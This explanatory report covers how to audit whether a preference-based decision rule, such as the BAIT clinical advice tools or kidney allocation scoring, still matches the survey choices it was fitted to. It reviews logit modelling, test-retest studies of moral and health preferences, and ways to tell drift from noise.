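# Auditing whether a deployed decision rule still matches the preferences it was fitted to

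## How does a decision rule get its weights from people's choices, and what can go out of date?

A preference-based decision rule is a scoring formula whose weights come from choices that people made in a survey. The survey describes imaginary cases, such as two patients who need the same kidney, and asks respondents which they would choose. A statistical model uses the answers to estimate preference weights, which measure how much each feature of a case counted towards the choice. An organisation then applies the weights to real cases. Health authorities use such weights to score how bad a state of health is, transplant systems use them to rank patients on a waiting list, and researchers in several Dutch hospitals have used them to build tools that advise doctors.

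The survey answers are stated preferences, which people give in reply to a hypothetical question, unlike preference data that come from watching real behaviour. They come from a particular group of people at a particular time, but the rule may stay in use for years while the staff, patients and treatments change. An audit checks whether the people whose answers set the weights would still give the same answers, and whether any change in those answers would alter the rule's decisions.

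### From answers to a score

The weights usually come from a discrete choice experiment, a survey in which people choose between options that have the same attributes at different levels. With two options, this is a pairwise comparison. Building the rule takes four steps: choosing the attributes, collecting people's choices, estimating the weights from those choices, and using the weights to score real cases.

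Experts and modellers make many judgements before anyone answers a question, as in the procedure that ten Broeke, Hulscher and colleagues (2021) describe in *BAIT* for medical decisions. Two to four experts define the decision, name the attributes that presumably affect it and set a range for each, such as 24 to 30 weeks for the length of a pregnancy. They remove combinations that could hardly occur in practice. The modellers decide whether each attribute has a linear effect, so that the twentieth year of life gained counts as much as the second, and whether some attributes have an extra effect in combination. They write the scenarios only after making these decisions. The worked example has fourteen attributes with two to four levels each, which allows more than five million combinations, and each expert answered 35. A statistical method called efficient design picks the few scenarios whose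 answers give the most information about the weights.

The model that turns the answers into weights usually rests on random utility theory. On this theory, as Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics*, each option has a value for the chooser with two parts. The systematic part, V, adds up the attributes, each multiplied by its weight. The random part covers everything about the choice that the researcher cannot observe. The person picks the option with the higher total. If the random parts are independent and follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, their difference follows a logistic curve, and the chance of choosing A over B is

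P(A over B) = exp(s·V(A)) / [exp(s·V(A)) + exp(s·V(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−s·[V(A) − V(B)]))

This is the logit model. In its older form, the Bradley-Terry model, each option has its own strength, which isn't calculated from attributes. The scale, s, is how closely choices follow the weights.

The example from here on is an invented rule for allocating one donor organ. It gives 0.10 points per year of life gained and 0.30 points per dependent child. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no children, so A scores 2.0. Patient B would gain 10 years and has two children, so B scores 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6. With s set to 1, the gap of 0.4 gives 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 0.60, so the model predicts that about 60% of choices between these two patients go to A. A rule that allocates by score gives the organ to A every time, even when survey choices are fairly evenly split.

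To estimate the weights, a program starts with a guess, calculates the probability it assigns to each choice people made, and adjusts the guess until the product of those probabilities stops rising. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood.

The adding-up assumption may not hold when the choices are moral. Smeele and colleagues, who reviewed 277 studies, warn that people facing moral dilemmas often rely on rules of thumb, emotion or a sense of what they owe someone, and that an ordinary linear model may misrepresent them. A respondent may believe that having children should never affect who gets an organ, or that a patient has a right to care whatever the totals. Such a person is not trading children against years, but the program will still estimate a rate at which they do. Other model forms exist, including one that allows for an aversion to taboo trade-offs, which ten Broeke and colleagues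 mention as an option. The applications described below all use some version of the logit.

### Why the data cannot separate scale from weights

In the formula, the scale s multiplies every weight. Suppose one group of respondents has weights of 0.10 and 0.30 and a scale of 1, while a second group has weights twice as large, 0.20 and 0.60, but chooses more erratically, with a scale of 0.5. For the second group, the gap in value between patients A and B is 0.8. Multiplying that by the scale gives 0.4, so the predicted share for A is again 60%. The two groups' predicted shares also match for any other pair of patients. Analysts can't tell the groups apart from one survey, however many answers it collects, because the answers depend only on the product of scale and weight. Software therefore fixes s at 1 and reports the product as "weights".

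Scale matters when comparing two surveys. Suppose the same people answer again a year later, tired and in a hurry, and their scale halves. The estimated weights fall to 0.05 and 0.15, as if people cared half as much about both attributes, and the predicted share for A drops to 55%. But A still ranks first, and one child still counts as much as three years of life, because scale cancels out of the ratio of the weights (0.15 / 0.05 = 0.30 / 0.10). This ratio is the rate of substitution, which is how much of one attribute makes up for a unit of another.

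Suppose instead that the respondents have come to care more about children, and the second survey gives weights of 0.10 and 0.50. One child now counts as much as five years, both patients score 2.0, and any further increase in the weight on children would put B first. To distinguish this kind of change from carelessness, an auditor needs a statistical test that estimates the scale of each survey separately.

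### BAIT: a logit model of doctors' advice

Behavioural Artificial Intelligence Technology, or BAIT, applies these methods to small groups of experts. It is developed and sold by Councyl, a spin-off company of Delft University of Technology, and several of the researchers who wrote the studies below founded the company or work for it. Clinicians judge hypothetical patients, and a logit model estimates their weights from those judgements. The resulting program takes in a real patient's details and reports what percentage of the expert group would recommend a given treatment. Colours on the screen mark the factors that pushed the figure up or down. In most versions, the clinicians answer a yes-or-no question about one patient at a time, and a constant in the formula represents the second option.

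The first use concerned necrotizing enterocolitis, a severe bowel disease of very premature babies. When drugs fail, doctors must advise the parents either to choose surgery or to let the child die in comfort care. Fifteen experts at the university hospital in Groningen each judged 35 imaginary babies, giving ten Broeke and colleagues 525 choices. The predicted share of experts advising surgery differed from the observed share by an average of 4.5 percentage points per scenario.

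Of 109 specialists invited from all the Dutch centres, 62 then took part in a national experiment, again with 35 scenarios each (van Varsseveld, ten Broeke and colleagues, 2023, *Surgery or comfort care for neonates with surgical necrotizing enterocolitis*). The brain scan had the most weight. One step up in its prognosis, from poor to intermediate or from intermediate to good, had a weight of 1.40, which multiplies the odds of advising surgery by about four. One step in the parents' wishes had a weight of 0.65. Parents can move two steps, from wanting comfort care through doubt to wanting surgery, for a total of 1.30, so in this model a scan result one step worse outweighs the whole difference between parents who want the operation and parents who do not.

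The first application in intensive care was the triage of Covid-19 patients. De Metz, Thoral and colleagues (2021) collected 1,000 decisions from 40 clinicians in two Amsterdam hospitals, 25 scenarios each, for *Behavioural artificial intelligence technology for COVID-19 intensivist triage decisions*. A later model, described in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026), uses twelve criteria and covers the decision to continue life support, continue it for a trial week or withdraw it. Of the 75 intensive care specialists and trainees invited from the same two hospitals, 36 completed the 25 cases.

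Only the newborn-surgery model has a published comparison with real hospital decisions. In *Do Treatment Choices by Artificial Intelligence Correspond to Reality?*, Verhoeven, Mulia and colleagues (2025) tested it on the records of 40 babies from Groningen, 20 who had surgery and 20 who received comfort care. A version with weights from 17 Groningen experts matched the actual decision in 85% of cases, and the national version in 80%. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same 40 babies to set the cutoffs for advising surgery rather than comfort care, which were 76% and 89%. With a cutoff of 50%, the national version would have advised surgery for at least three quarters of the babies who received comfort care.

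For nine babies, the result from one or both versions did not match what the doctors had done, and in six of these cases the doctors had followed the parents' wishes. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that parents' wishes may carry more weight in practice than in the choice experiment. That would be a fault in the original measurement, not a sign that the weights had gone out of date. The babies were all admitted to the hospital between 2012 and mid-2022, so the comparison can't show how well the weights hold up later.

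*eXplainable AI in Personalized Mental Healthcare*, a report by Councyl, NiceDay and Deeploy, describes a version for use outside hospitals, by therapists on the online therapy platform NiceDay. It ranks clients by how much they may need contact between sessions. At the time of the report, therapists were using it in a testing environment.

None of these teams reports retesting the clinicians, which would mean asking the same people the same questions again in a later round, or wave. The therapists came closest. They judged a set of real, anonymised cases twice, but the second time they could see the model's recommendation, so a changed answer could come from the recommendation or from the therapist's own inconsistency. The companies estimated the recommendation's influence from 270 observations and found no statistically significant effect.

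Groningen allows another rough comparison, because its experts took part in both the pilot and the national experiment, which used the same fourteen factors. Parents' wishes made up 13% of the total importance of all factors in the pilot and 9.5% in the later Groningen version. The state of the baby's circulation rose from about 3%, going by the published weights, to 9.4%. With 15 and 17 respondents, either shift could easily be noise. The results also do not link individuals across the two rounds, and the two models code several factors differently, so the shifts are not clear evidence that preferences changed.

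Without a retest, the program's main output is also ambiguous. If it reports that 60% of experts would advise surgery, six in ten experts might always advise it, or every expert might advise it six times out of ten. A model with a single set of weights for the whole group, such as the one Thoral and colleagues fitted, gives the same figure in both cases. The difference matters to a doctor who wants to know whether colleagues disagree with each other or each waver, and asking the same experts again is the direct way to find out.

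Test-retest reliability is how closely the same people's answers, or the weights fitted to them, match across two waves of data collection. Validity is whether a measurement captures what it is meant to capture, and consistent answers alone do not establish that.

### What can come apart after fitting

A rule can go out of date because of changes in individuals' preferences, the make-up of the population, the case mix (the range of real cases the rule is applied to), the attributes that matter, or the software. From here on, "drift" means a lasting change in preferences, population or case mix after the rule was fitted.

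People change their minds, sometimes quickly. In *Smart software assistant knows what your colleagues would do*, Caspar Chorus, a professor of choice behaviour and co-founder of Councyl, said that doctors treating Covid-19 patients were using different criteria from a year earlier, or giving the same criteria different importance. He gave no figures, but the claim is plausible because doctors learned so much about the disease in that year. A triage model fitted to their choices in the first months would not have reflected what they learned later.

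A group's weights can change when its membership changes, even if no member's preferences do. In the national newborn study, paediatric surgeons advised surgery in 62% of scenarios and neonatologists in 57%, and the figure ranged from 53% to 63% across the four largest centres. In the Groningen pilot, reported in the thesis *A new approach to artificial intelligence for decision support* (ten Broeke, 2020), older and more experienced doctors advised against surgery more often than their juniors and were more confident in their advice, at 78% on average against 69%. A wave of retirements would therefore change the group's weights. Four of Verhoeven and colleagues' 40 babies fell on different sides of the decision threshold depending on whether the weights came from Groningen or the whole country, which gives a sense of how many decisions such a shift could change.

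Differences in scale make it hard to compare weights between groups. Thoral and colleagues found that trainees gave frailty much more weight than specialists did, with estimates of −3.08 and −0.70 for continuing treatment rather than withdrawing it. But most of the trainees' other weights were larger too, which could happen if they simply answered more consistently. Rates of substitution avoid this problem. Dividing each group's frailty weight by its age weight shows that a one-step increase in frailty counts like roughly 6 extra years of age for the specialists and 17 for the trainees. The difference in frailty weights is therefore probably not all due to scale, though the ratios are imprecise because there were only ten trainees.

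The case mix matters because a choice experiment spreads its scenarios evenly over the possibilities, whereas real cases are not evenly spread. A criterion can therefore seem to lose influence when real cases are added, even if no therapist has changed their view of it. When the three companies behind the therapists' tool re-estimated its weights with newly collected choices added, a third of the data came from real clients. In the model for the beginning of treatment, four of the seven criteria lost statistical significance and one new criterion gained it. The companies attribute this partly to how little real clients varied. On one criterion, about keeping a diary, 80% of the observations had the same value. The model's accuracy hardly changed, going from 70% to 68%.

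A simplification in the rule can also start to matter when new kinds of cases arise. Suppose respondents never judged anyone who stood to gain more than 20 years, and a new treatment then offers some patients 40. The example rule gives those patients 4.0 points by extending a straight line beyond the gains respondents judged. Thoral and colleagues also used straight lines in their model for simplicity, although they found that the effects of age, life expectancy, and lung and kidney damage were nonlinear.

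It is harder to notice that an attribute has started to matter when the rule leaves it out. Admission capacity was among the most important factors in the Covid-19 triage model. The later life-support model omits bed strain, staffing, local policy, religious belief, earlier family meetings and the course of particular diseases, though Thoral and colleagues acknowledge that any of these can affect the decision. If beds became scarce again, adjusting the model's twelve weights would not properly represent the shortage. Among the 40 newborns, one weighed under 500 grams and had continuing sepsis and a dangerously low platelet count. The parents wanted surgery and both versions of the model favoured it, but the doctors decided against it, partly for reasons the model did not directly include. Conversely, intensive care doctors had suggested including the expected length of stay, but it had no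 significant effect on their choices.

A software update can change the advice even if the weights stay the same. The newborn program treats a blank field as neutral, so an update that filled blanks with an average value would change the scores of every baby with an incomplete record. Moving the dividing line from 76% to 89% would change the advice more.

Some changes to the software are deliberate. In *Transparent Decision Support in ever-changing healthcare contexts*, a master's thesis written at Councyl, Schrama (2021) argues that a decision aid will lose accuracy if it cannot take in new clinical developments, and designs a version of BAIT that learns from doctors' real decisions. Doctors could set how heavily real decisions count against the original survey answers, exclude the choices of a subgroup such as junior staff, and return to an earlier model. Schrama recognises that this freedom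 may let unintended subjectivity into the updates. Ten Broeke and colleagues say that BAIT may also have a weakness compared with rule-based systems such as clinical guidelines, because a misjudgement in the original survey may carry over into practice if the program's output unduly influences doctors. If that happens, weights refitted to those doctors' decisions would partly reproduce the old weights, and could look stable for that reason alone.

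## How often do people give the same answer when asked again?

None of the Dutch teams reports retesting its clinicians, so the evidence on repeated answers comes from other surveys. Psychologists have retested members of the public on moral choices, including who should get a kidney, and economists have done the same for choices about health care and the environment. Almost everyone repeats their answer when one option is clearly better, but when each option is better in some ways, roughly 10% to 40% of answers change, depending on the survey.

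### The same kidney patients, up to twenty times

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two online studies in which people chose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and participants could take part in ten sessions over two weeks. In the first study, the patients differed in years of life gained, number of dependent children, past drinking and number of serious crimes committed. In the second, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity.

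Most pairs were random, but six appeared in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers swapped the patients' sides and shuffled the order of the attributes to make repeated pairs harder to recognise. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second. They analysed only those who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers, which left 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

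Their main measure is response stability, the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that match that person's most frequent answer. With two options, it can't fall below 50%. Each pair appeared about 18 times in the second study. Someone who answered 18 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average, because one patient would usually be chosen more often by chance.

Response stability was 99% or more in both studies for the three repeated pairs with an obvious answer. For the three pairs meant to divide people, it was 90% to 95% in the first study, where only one of the pairs did divide them, and 86% to 88% in the second. On these pairs, some people split their choices evenly while others always made the same choice. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

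In one of the divisive pairs, patient A was underweight, would gain 10 years of life and had waited five years. Patient B was obese, would gain 20 years and had waited three. Patient A could work fewer hours but had an elderly dependent. A received 53% of all the choices, but the average participant chose the same patient 86% of the time. If every participant had chosen A with a 53% probability each time, response stability would have been close to the coin-tosser's 59%. Most of the split therefore came from participants disagreeing with each other. A BAIT-style report that "60% of experts" favour a treatment doesn't show whether the experts disagree with each other or are individually undecided, which could be determined here because participants were asked repeatedly.

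Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) used a similar design with far more people in *Moral Change or Noise?*. Of the 1,410 who took part, they kept the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. Sessions were about two days apart on average. The patients differed on eight attributes, which were most of those in the earlier studies plus the chance that the body would reject the kidney. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

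### Models fitted to each session

A decision rule uses weights, so an auditor also needs to know whether a person's answers lead to the same model each time. Both teams fitted a separate model to each participant's answers from each session. They counted how often a participant's models from different sessions would give the kidney to the same patient, including in pairs the participant had never seen.

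In Boerstler and colleagues' studies, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on about 74%. The comparison is uneven because the researchers fitted each model in the same-person comparison to one session, but each model in the different-person comparison to all of that person's sessions. Models based on less data are less exact, which lowers the same-person agreement and makes the gap look smaller.

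The researchers also simulated a respondent who always followed the same fixed rule. Models fitted to that respondent's separate sessions agreed on only 88% to 89% of pairs. More than half of the 20% disagreement could therefore arise with a perfectly consistent person, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely. Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next, but the comparison doesn't establish that. The simulated respondent made no mistakes, and models fitted to a real person with fixed weights who made occasional mistakes would also agree on fewer than 88% of pairs.

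Keswani and colleagues corrected their measure for chance agreement. Their score for "model stability" is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, the score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Identical models score 1, and models that agree no more than chance score 0. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two sets of judgements, corrects for chance in the same way. The score fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12).

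They then divided the participants at the median on both response stability and model stability:

| | Steadier models | Less steady models |
|---|---|---|
| Steadier answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less steady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

A median split labels about half the sample unstable no matter how consistent people are, so the groups show only relative stability. Both groups with steadier answers relied on fewer attributes over the sessions and gave more weight to the one that mattered most to them. The 55 people with less steady answers but steadier models used many attributes throughout.

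The 153 who were less steady on both counts used the most attributes and kept changing how much each one mattered. As evidence of the changing weights, Keswani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between session number and "model shift". But model shift is a running total of squared changes, so it never falls. The correlation would be positive for anyone whose fitted weights moved at all, including someone who was just answering erratically.

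### Predicting the answers of unsteady people

Keswani and colleagues also tested how well AI models could predict the participants' choices. They trained one type of neural network separately for each person, using 80% of that person's answers, and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. They also trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on half of everyone's answers pooled together, and the gap was only 5 points. The smaller gap is not an advantage, because the pooled model made more errors for every group and had not learned the steady people's individual rules well either.

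A gap of this kind is almost unavoidable. If someone gives different answers to the same question, no model given only the question can predict them all. The test answers came from the same sessions as the training answers, so the gap doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed over time.

In a second test, which is more useful to an auditor, the researchers trained the neural network on one session and tracked its errors through the sessions that followed. For the least steady group, errors rose significantly over time when the training data came from the first, third or fourth session, and the rise narrowly missed significance when the data came from the second. The increase was modest. In Keswani and colleagues' published regression for models trained on the first session, the error rate rose over the next four sessions by about 4 percentage points for the least steady group and by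 about 2 for the steadiest.

A person who is equally erratic throughout would have a high but steady error rate. A rising rate means that something changed, possibly the weights or, if people grew tired, the scale. Dropout may also contribute, because the latest answers come only from the 132 people who completed all five sessions.

### Sacrificing one person to save five

Both options in those surveys are actions, because the kidney has to go to someone. In a sacrificial dilemma, the choice is between causing one death to prevent five and doing nothing. For *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave six such dilemmas to people from the UK and the US, with six to eight days between waves. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not". The researchers changed the characters' names in the second wave so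 that fewer people would remember the stories.

About half of the ratings changed at least a little. Some 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse, ranging from 8% to 20% across the dilemmas. These moves were large, averaging 3.6 points. Another 11% of ratings moved onto or off the neutral midpoint, which leaves about three quarters on the same side as before. More than half of the participants crossed the midpoint on at least one dilemma, and most of those did so on only one or two, so the changes didn't come from a few erratic people.

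Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong ran a third wave a week later, which helped to show whether people had reconsidered their judgements. A change of mind made for a reason should usually last. But they found that a person who had reversed a judgement between the first two waves had about five times the odds of reversing it again between the second and third. People who scored higher on tests of reflective or open-minded thinking were no more likely to change their ratings. Most of these reversals therefore don't look like considered changes of view.

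The dilemmas are extreme, but they don't seem to produce unusually unstable answers. The correlation between ratings in the first two waves was 0.66, where 1 would mean people kept exactly the same relative positions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong report that an earlier retest of sacrificial dilemmas also gave 0.66, and that retests of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks about general moral principles, range from 0.46 to 0.82. In an earlier thesis, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren compared dilemmas directly with two moral questionnaires and found them similarly stable.

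### The longer record from health and environmental surveys

Economists have been retesting choice experiments since at least 2000, usually by surveying people twice and counting how many of their choices were identical. Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012) summarise three retests from health economics in *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*. Bryan and colleagues (2000) asked British students about treatments for knee injuries, Ryan and colleagues (2006) interviewed people aged 60 and over about social care, and Skjoldborg and colleagues (2009) asked Danish patients with rheumatoid arthritis about medication. All three surveys offered two options at a time.

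Liebe and colleagues' own survey was about wind farms in central Germany. Each question offered three programmes. One had no extra cost, while the other two restricted wind power, for instance by keeping turbines further from homes, and usually raised the monthly electricity bill. Eleven months later, 172 of the original 355 respondents answered the same five questions again. One in five repeated all five of their original answers, and 6% changed every answer.

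The longest follow-up here is Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet's *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests of Discrete Choice Experiment* (2016). They asked 1,000 people in Switzerland about paying to remove traces of medicines, pesticides and other chemicals from waste water, and sent them the same six questions after six months and again after two years. Each question offered two policies and the option of no change.

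Mørkbak and Olsen used real purchases in *A within-sample investigation of test–retest reliability in choice experiment surveys*. Twenty-five people in Copenhagen chose between bags of apples, knowing they would have to buy the bag they picked in one randomly drawn question. They came back two weeks later and repeated the exercise.

Two more studies retested surveys that score health states by asking respondents to compare descriptions of ill health. Gamper, Holzner and colleagues retested a survey for a cancer-specific score in Germany and France (*Test-Retest Reliability of Discrete Choice Experiment for Valuations of QLU-C10D Health States*). Xie, Wu and Chen (2022) retested one for a general health score in China (*Discrete choice experiment with duration versus time trade-off*).

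| Retest | Subject | People retested | Gap | Options | Identical choices | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryan and colleagues | Knee treatment | Most of 585 | 2 weeks | 2 | 86% | 0.65 |
| Ryan and colleagues | Social care | 47 | 11 to 60 days | 2 | 82% | 0.64 |
| Skjoldborg and colleagues | Arthritis drugs | 145, then 130 | About 4 months | 2 | 76%, then 87% | not given |
| Gamper and colleagues, Germany | Health states | 300 | 4 to 6 weeks | 2 | 80% | 0.61 |
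| Gamper and colleagues, France | Health states | 305 | 4 to 6 weeks | 2 | 71% | 0.41 |
| Xie and colleagues | Health states | 162 | 2 weeks | 2 | 76% | 0.53 |
| Mørkbak and Olsen | Apples | 25 | 2 weeks | 3 | 79% | 0.62 |
| Brouwer and colleagues | Water pollution | 131 | 6 months, then 2 years | 3 | 63%, then 59% | not given |
| Liebe and colleagues | Wind farms | 172 | 11 months | 3 | 59% | 0.38 |

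Two other environmental retests gave results similar to those in the last two rows. Rigby and Burton (2011) found that 64% of choices were identical after six months (cited in Mørkbak and Olsen), and Schaafsma and colleagues (2014) found that 57% were after about a year (cited in Brouwer and colleagues).

In the two rows from Gamper and colleagues, the questionnaire and the gap were the same in both countries, but agreement differed by almost ten percentage points. An auditor therefore can't assume that a reliability figure from one population holds for another.

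Some retests compare fitted weights without reporting how many individual answers matched. One example is *Stability of Stated Preferences* (Luyten and Kessels, 2023), which compares Belgians' priorities for publicly funded vaccines in December 2019 with those in April 2020, during the first Covid-19 lockdown. In the full samples, preventing deaths became less important, while eradicating a disease and certainty that the vaccine works became more important. Among the 612 people who answered both times, only the change for deaths was statistically significant. Luyten and Kessels call the changes relatively small given how much had happened in between.

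### What predicts a reversed answer

The best-supported predictor of whether people repeat their answer is how close the two options are for the person choosing. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each participant's weights, used them to score the patients, and compared the gap in scores with response stability. On the divisive pairs, people answered more consistently when the gap was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.54. Keswani and colleagues found the same pattern, as did Mørkbak and Olsen. The logit model also predicts this pattern, since a small difference in value makes the two options almost equally likely to be chosen.

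These results may be partly circular. Boerstler and colleagues included the repeated pairs when they estimated the weights, so a person who kept switching their answer on a pair would tend to get similar scores for its two patients. Keswani and colleagues avoided this by estimating the weights from the other pairs only. But they measured difficulty without rescaling the weights, and erratic answers shrink all of a person's weights together, which makes every pair look close. Boerstler and colleagues avoided that problem by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size. Each study avoids the other's problem, so the finding is probably sound.

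Boerstler and colleagues point out that close cases reveal the most about where a person draws the line between two patients, but people's answers to them are also the least dependable. A survey full of close cases will therefore show more reversals than one full of easy cases, even with the same respondents.

Conflict between attributes seems to make a choice unstable, and the number of attributes that differ matters less. One of Boerstler and colleagues' pairs differed on all five attributes and still had 99% response stability, because nearly everyone thought one patient had the better claim. In Keswani and colleagues' survey, the most stable pairs differed on all eight attributes, with seven favouring the same patient. People reversed their answers more often on pairs that differed on only four attributes, two favouring each patient. Keswani and colleagues also report that people who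 took more attributes into account changed their answers more often.

Studies disagree on whether people who are more certain of an answer are more likely to repeat it. Brouwer and colleagues asked respondents to rate their certainty from 0 to 10 after each choice, and higher ratings predicted a repeated answer in all three comparisons between waves. Mørkbak and Olsen found no such effect, but they had only 25 respondents and asked about certainty for the survey as a whole. Brouwer and colleagues also found that a larger difference between the options predicted a repeated answer after six months but not after two years. They suggest that people had learned and refined their preferences in the meantime.

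Haste doesn't explain many reversals. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, answers that went against a person's usual choice took about 1.5 to 4.5 seconds longer on average than answers that matched it. Response stability was 92% for answers that took at least nine seconds and 93% overall, so leaving out the faster answers would not have raised it. Slower answers were also associated with more reversals in Mørkbak and Olsen's study and, modestly, in Keswani and colleagues'. Simple slips don't seem to be the cause either. In their second study, Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to confirm each choice or go back, and for the repeated pairs people went back less than 2% of the time.

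Neither Liebe and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues found a noteworthy link between how consistently people answered and characteristics such as age, sex and education. Liebe and colleagues also asked respondents what had happened since the first survey. A quarter reported a change in their finances and 58% had dealt with the subject of wind power in some way, but neither group was noticeably less consistent than the rest.

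### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The studies in the table differ in too many ways besides their subject to support the conclusion that preferences about medical treatment are firmer than preferences about wind farms.

More options give people more ways to change their answer. Two people choosing at random between two equally popular options match half the time, but with three options they match only a third of the time. In Liebe and colleagues' survey, many of the changed answers were switches between the two programmes that restricted wind power. Counting only whether a person chose the no-cost programme or one of the others raises agreement from 59% to 75%, which is close to the lower figures for two-option surveys.

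Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it doesn't make the studies equivalent. On the same two-way count, kappa for the wind farm survey rises only from 0.38 to about 0.46. Mørkbak and Olsen's three-option survey has a kappa of 0.62, about the same as Ryan and colleagues' two-option survey.

How stable people's answers appear can also depend on the measure. Response stability of 86% is a weaker result than 86% identical choices, because someone who picks the same patient 86% of the time will give matching answers on two random occasions only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). After adjusting for differences between participants, the divisive pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' study would produce roughly 80% identical choices in an ordinary two-wave retest. That is in the middle of the range for the two-option health surveys, so there is no sign here that moral choices about kidneys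 are especially unstable.

Besides the choice experiment, Xie and colleagues had their respondents do a time trade-off, in which people say how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period in a worse state. Only 59% of the values were identical two weeks later, yet the intraclass correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers agree, was 0.958 out of a possible 1. Most of the changed values must have moved very little, but a small change lowers the count of exact matches as much as a complete reversal does.

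People who are asked again soon may repeat an answer because they remember it, which makes them look more consistent than they are, while a longer gap gives their circumstances and views time to change. Brouwer and colleagues showed 250 people the first question again later in the same survey, and 80% gave the same answer. Agreement was 63% after six months and 59% after two years. A fifth of the answers changed within minutes, when hardly anyone's values could have changed. The further drop by six months could come from changing preferences, but fading memory would have the same effect.

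The students in Bryan and colleagues' study repeated 86% of their choices both in a second questionnaire straight after the first and in another two weeks later.

To test memory, Mørkbak and Olsen asked people at the retest whether they had changed any answers. About 68% did not know. People who believed they had changed nothing repeated 90% of their choices, compared with 83% for those who believed they had changed some, so people had only a vague idea of whether their answers had changed. The questionnaire had 127 questions, which would have made any one answer hard to recall. A panel of doctors who see a short list of memorable cases might remember far more.

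Dropout is the hardest of these problems to correct. Ryan and colleagues retested 47 of 357 people, Keswani and colleagues analysed 29% of those who took part, and Brouwer and colleagues had 30% of respondents return after six months and 25% after two years. The people who stay may be more interested or more careful than those who leave. Brouwer and colleagues found some evidence of this. Members of environmental organisations were more likely to return for the two-year retest, and they were more consistent in two of the three comparisons between waves. If the same holds elsewhere, the published figures overstate how consistent the original respondents would have been. Removing careless respondents has a similar effect, and researchers differ widely in how many they remove. Luyten and Kessels excluded 35% of their respondents for reasons such as nonsensical comments or implausibly fast answers.

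None of these retests involved clinicians judging the kind of patients they treat. Boerstler and colleagues acknowledge that doctors or kidney patients might be more or less consistent than their participants, who had no stake in the outcome. Experience could make a specialist's answers steadier, but a specialist may also notice more conflicting considerations, which was associated with more reversals in the kidney surveys.

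## How can an auditor tell a change of preference from noise?

If 20% of answers change between two waves, many of them might have changed even if everyone's preferences had stayed the same. In the logit model, the random part of an option's value differs each time a person answers, so people with fixed preferences still reverse close choices. An auditor needs to know how many reversals to expect from fixed preferences before treating any as a sign of drift.

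### How often fixed preferences produce matching answers

Suppose a person with fixed preferences chooses patient A over patient B with probability p, and each answer is independent of the last. Two answers match if the person picks A both times, which has probability p × p, or B both times, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). So

chance of a match = p² + (1 − p)²

In the donor-organ example, A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.6, which makes p about 0.60 and the chance of a match 52%. Someone whose preferences haven't changed will therefore give a different answer almost half the time. When one patient would gain 20 more years than another and they have the same number of children, the gap in scores is 2.0, which raises p to 0.88 and the chance of a match to 79%. An auditor can calculate the chance of a match for every question in a survey, and the average is the agreement to expect if nobody's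 preferences or scale have changed.

By the same formula, a response stability of 86% gives a match rate of 76%. If stability varies within a group, the average match rate is higher than the formula gives for the average stability, by twice the variance in stability. On the pair that split Boerstler and colleagues' participants almost evenly, stability had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, which adds about 4 points and brings the expected match rate to about 80%.

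The p in the formula has to be one person's probability. On that same pair, patient A received 53% of all choices, and using 0.53 as p gives an expected match of only 50%. With that baseline, an auditor could see agreement fall from 80% to 60% and still conclude that people were more consistent than expected. A model with one set of weights for a whole group causes the same problem. Auditors can avoid it by fitting weights that vary from person to person, or by asking each person the same question several times.

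The logit model predicts that even a person with fixed weights and a fixed scale will reverse their answers more often on pairs they find difficult. Keswani and colleagues found this pattern in their kidney survey and say it shows that the reversals are not just random noise. Since the model predicts the same pattern, it isn't evidence that anyone's preferences changed.

### What kappa leaves out

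The chance agreement in Cohen's kappa is what would occur if the second set of answers had nothing to do with the first. In Liebe and colleagues' wind farm survey, 505 of 860 choices matched, or 58.7%. The three programmes received 37.3%, 35.3% and 27.3% of the choices in the first wave, and 34.8%, 36.9% and 28.4% in the second. Unrelated answers with those shares would match 0.373 × 0.348 + 0.353 × 0.369 + 0.273 × 0.284 = 33.8% of the time, so

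kappa = (0.587 − 0.338) / (1 − 0.338) = 0.38

On one common scale, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial", though Liebe and colleagues note that such divisions are arbitrary.

Kappa can be low even when preferences have not drifted. If everyone in a group has the same fixed preferences and chooses A with a probability of 0.60, their answers match 52% of the time. Unrelated answers with the same shares would match just as often, so kappa is zero. Kappa also falls when nearly everyone picks the same option, because chance agreement is then very high.

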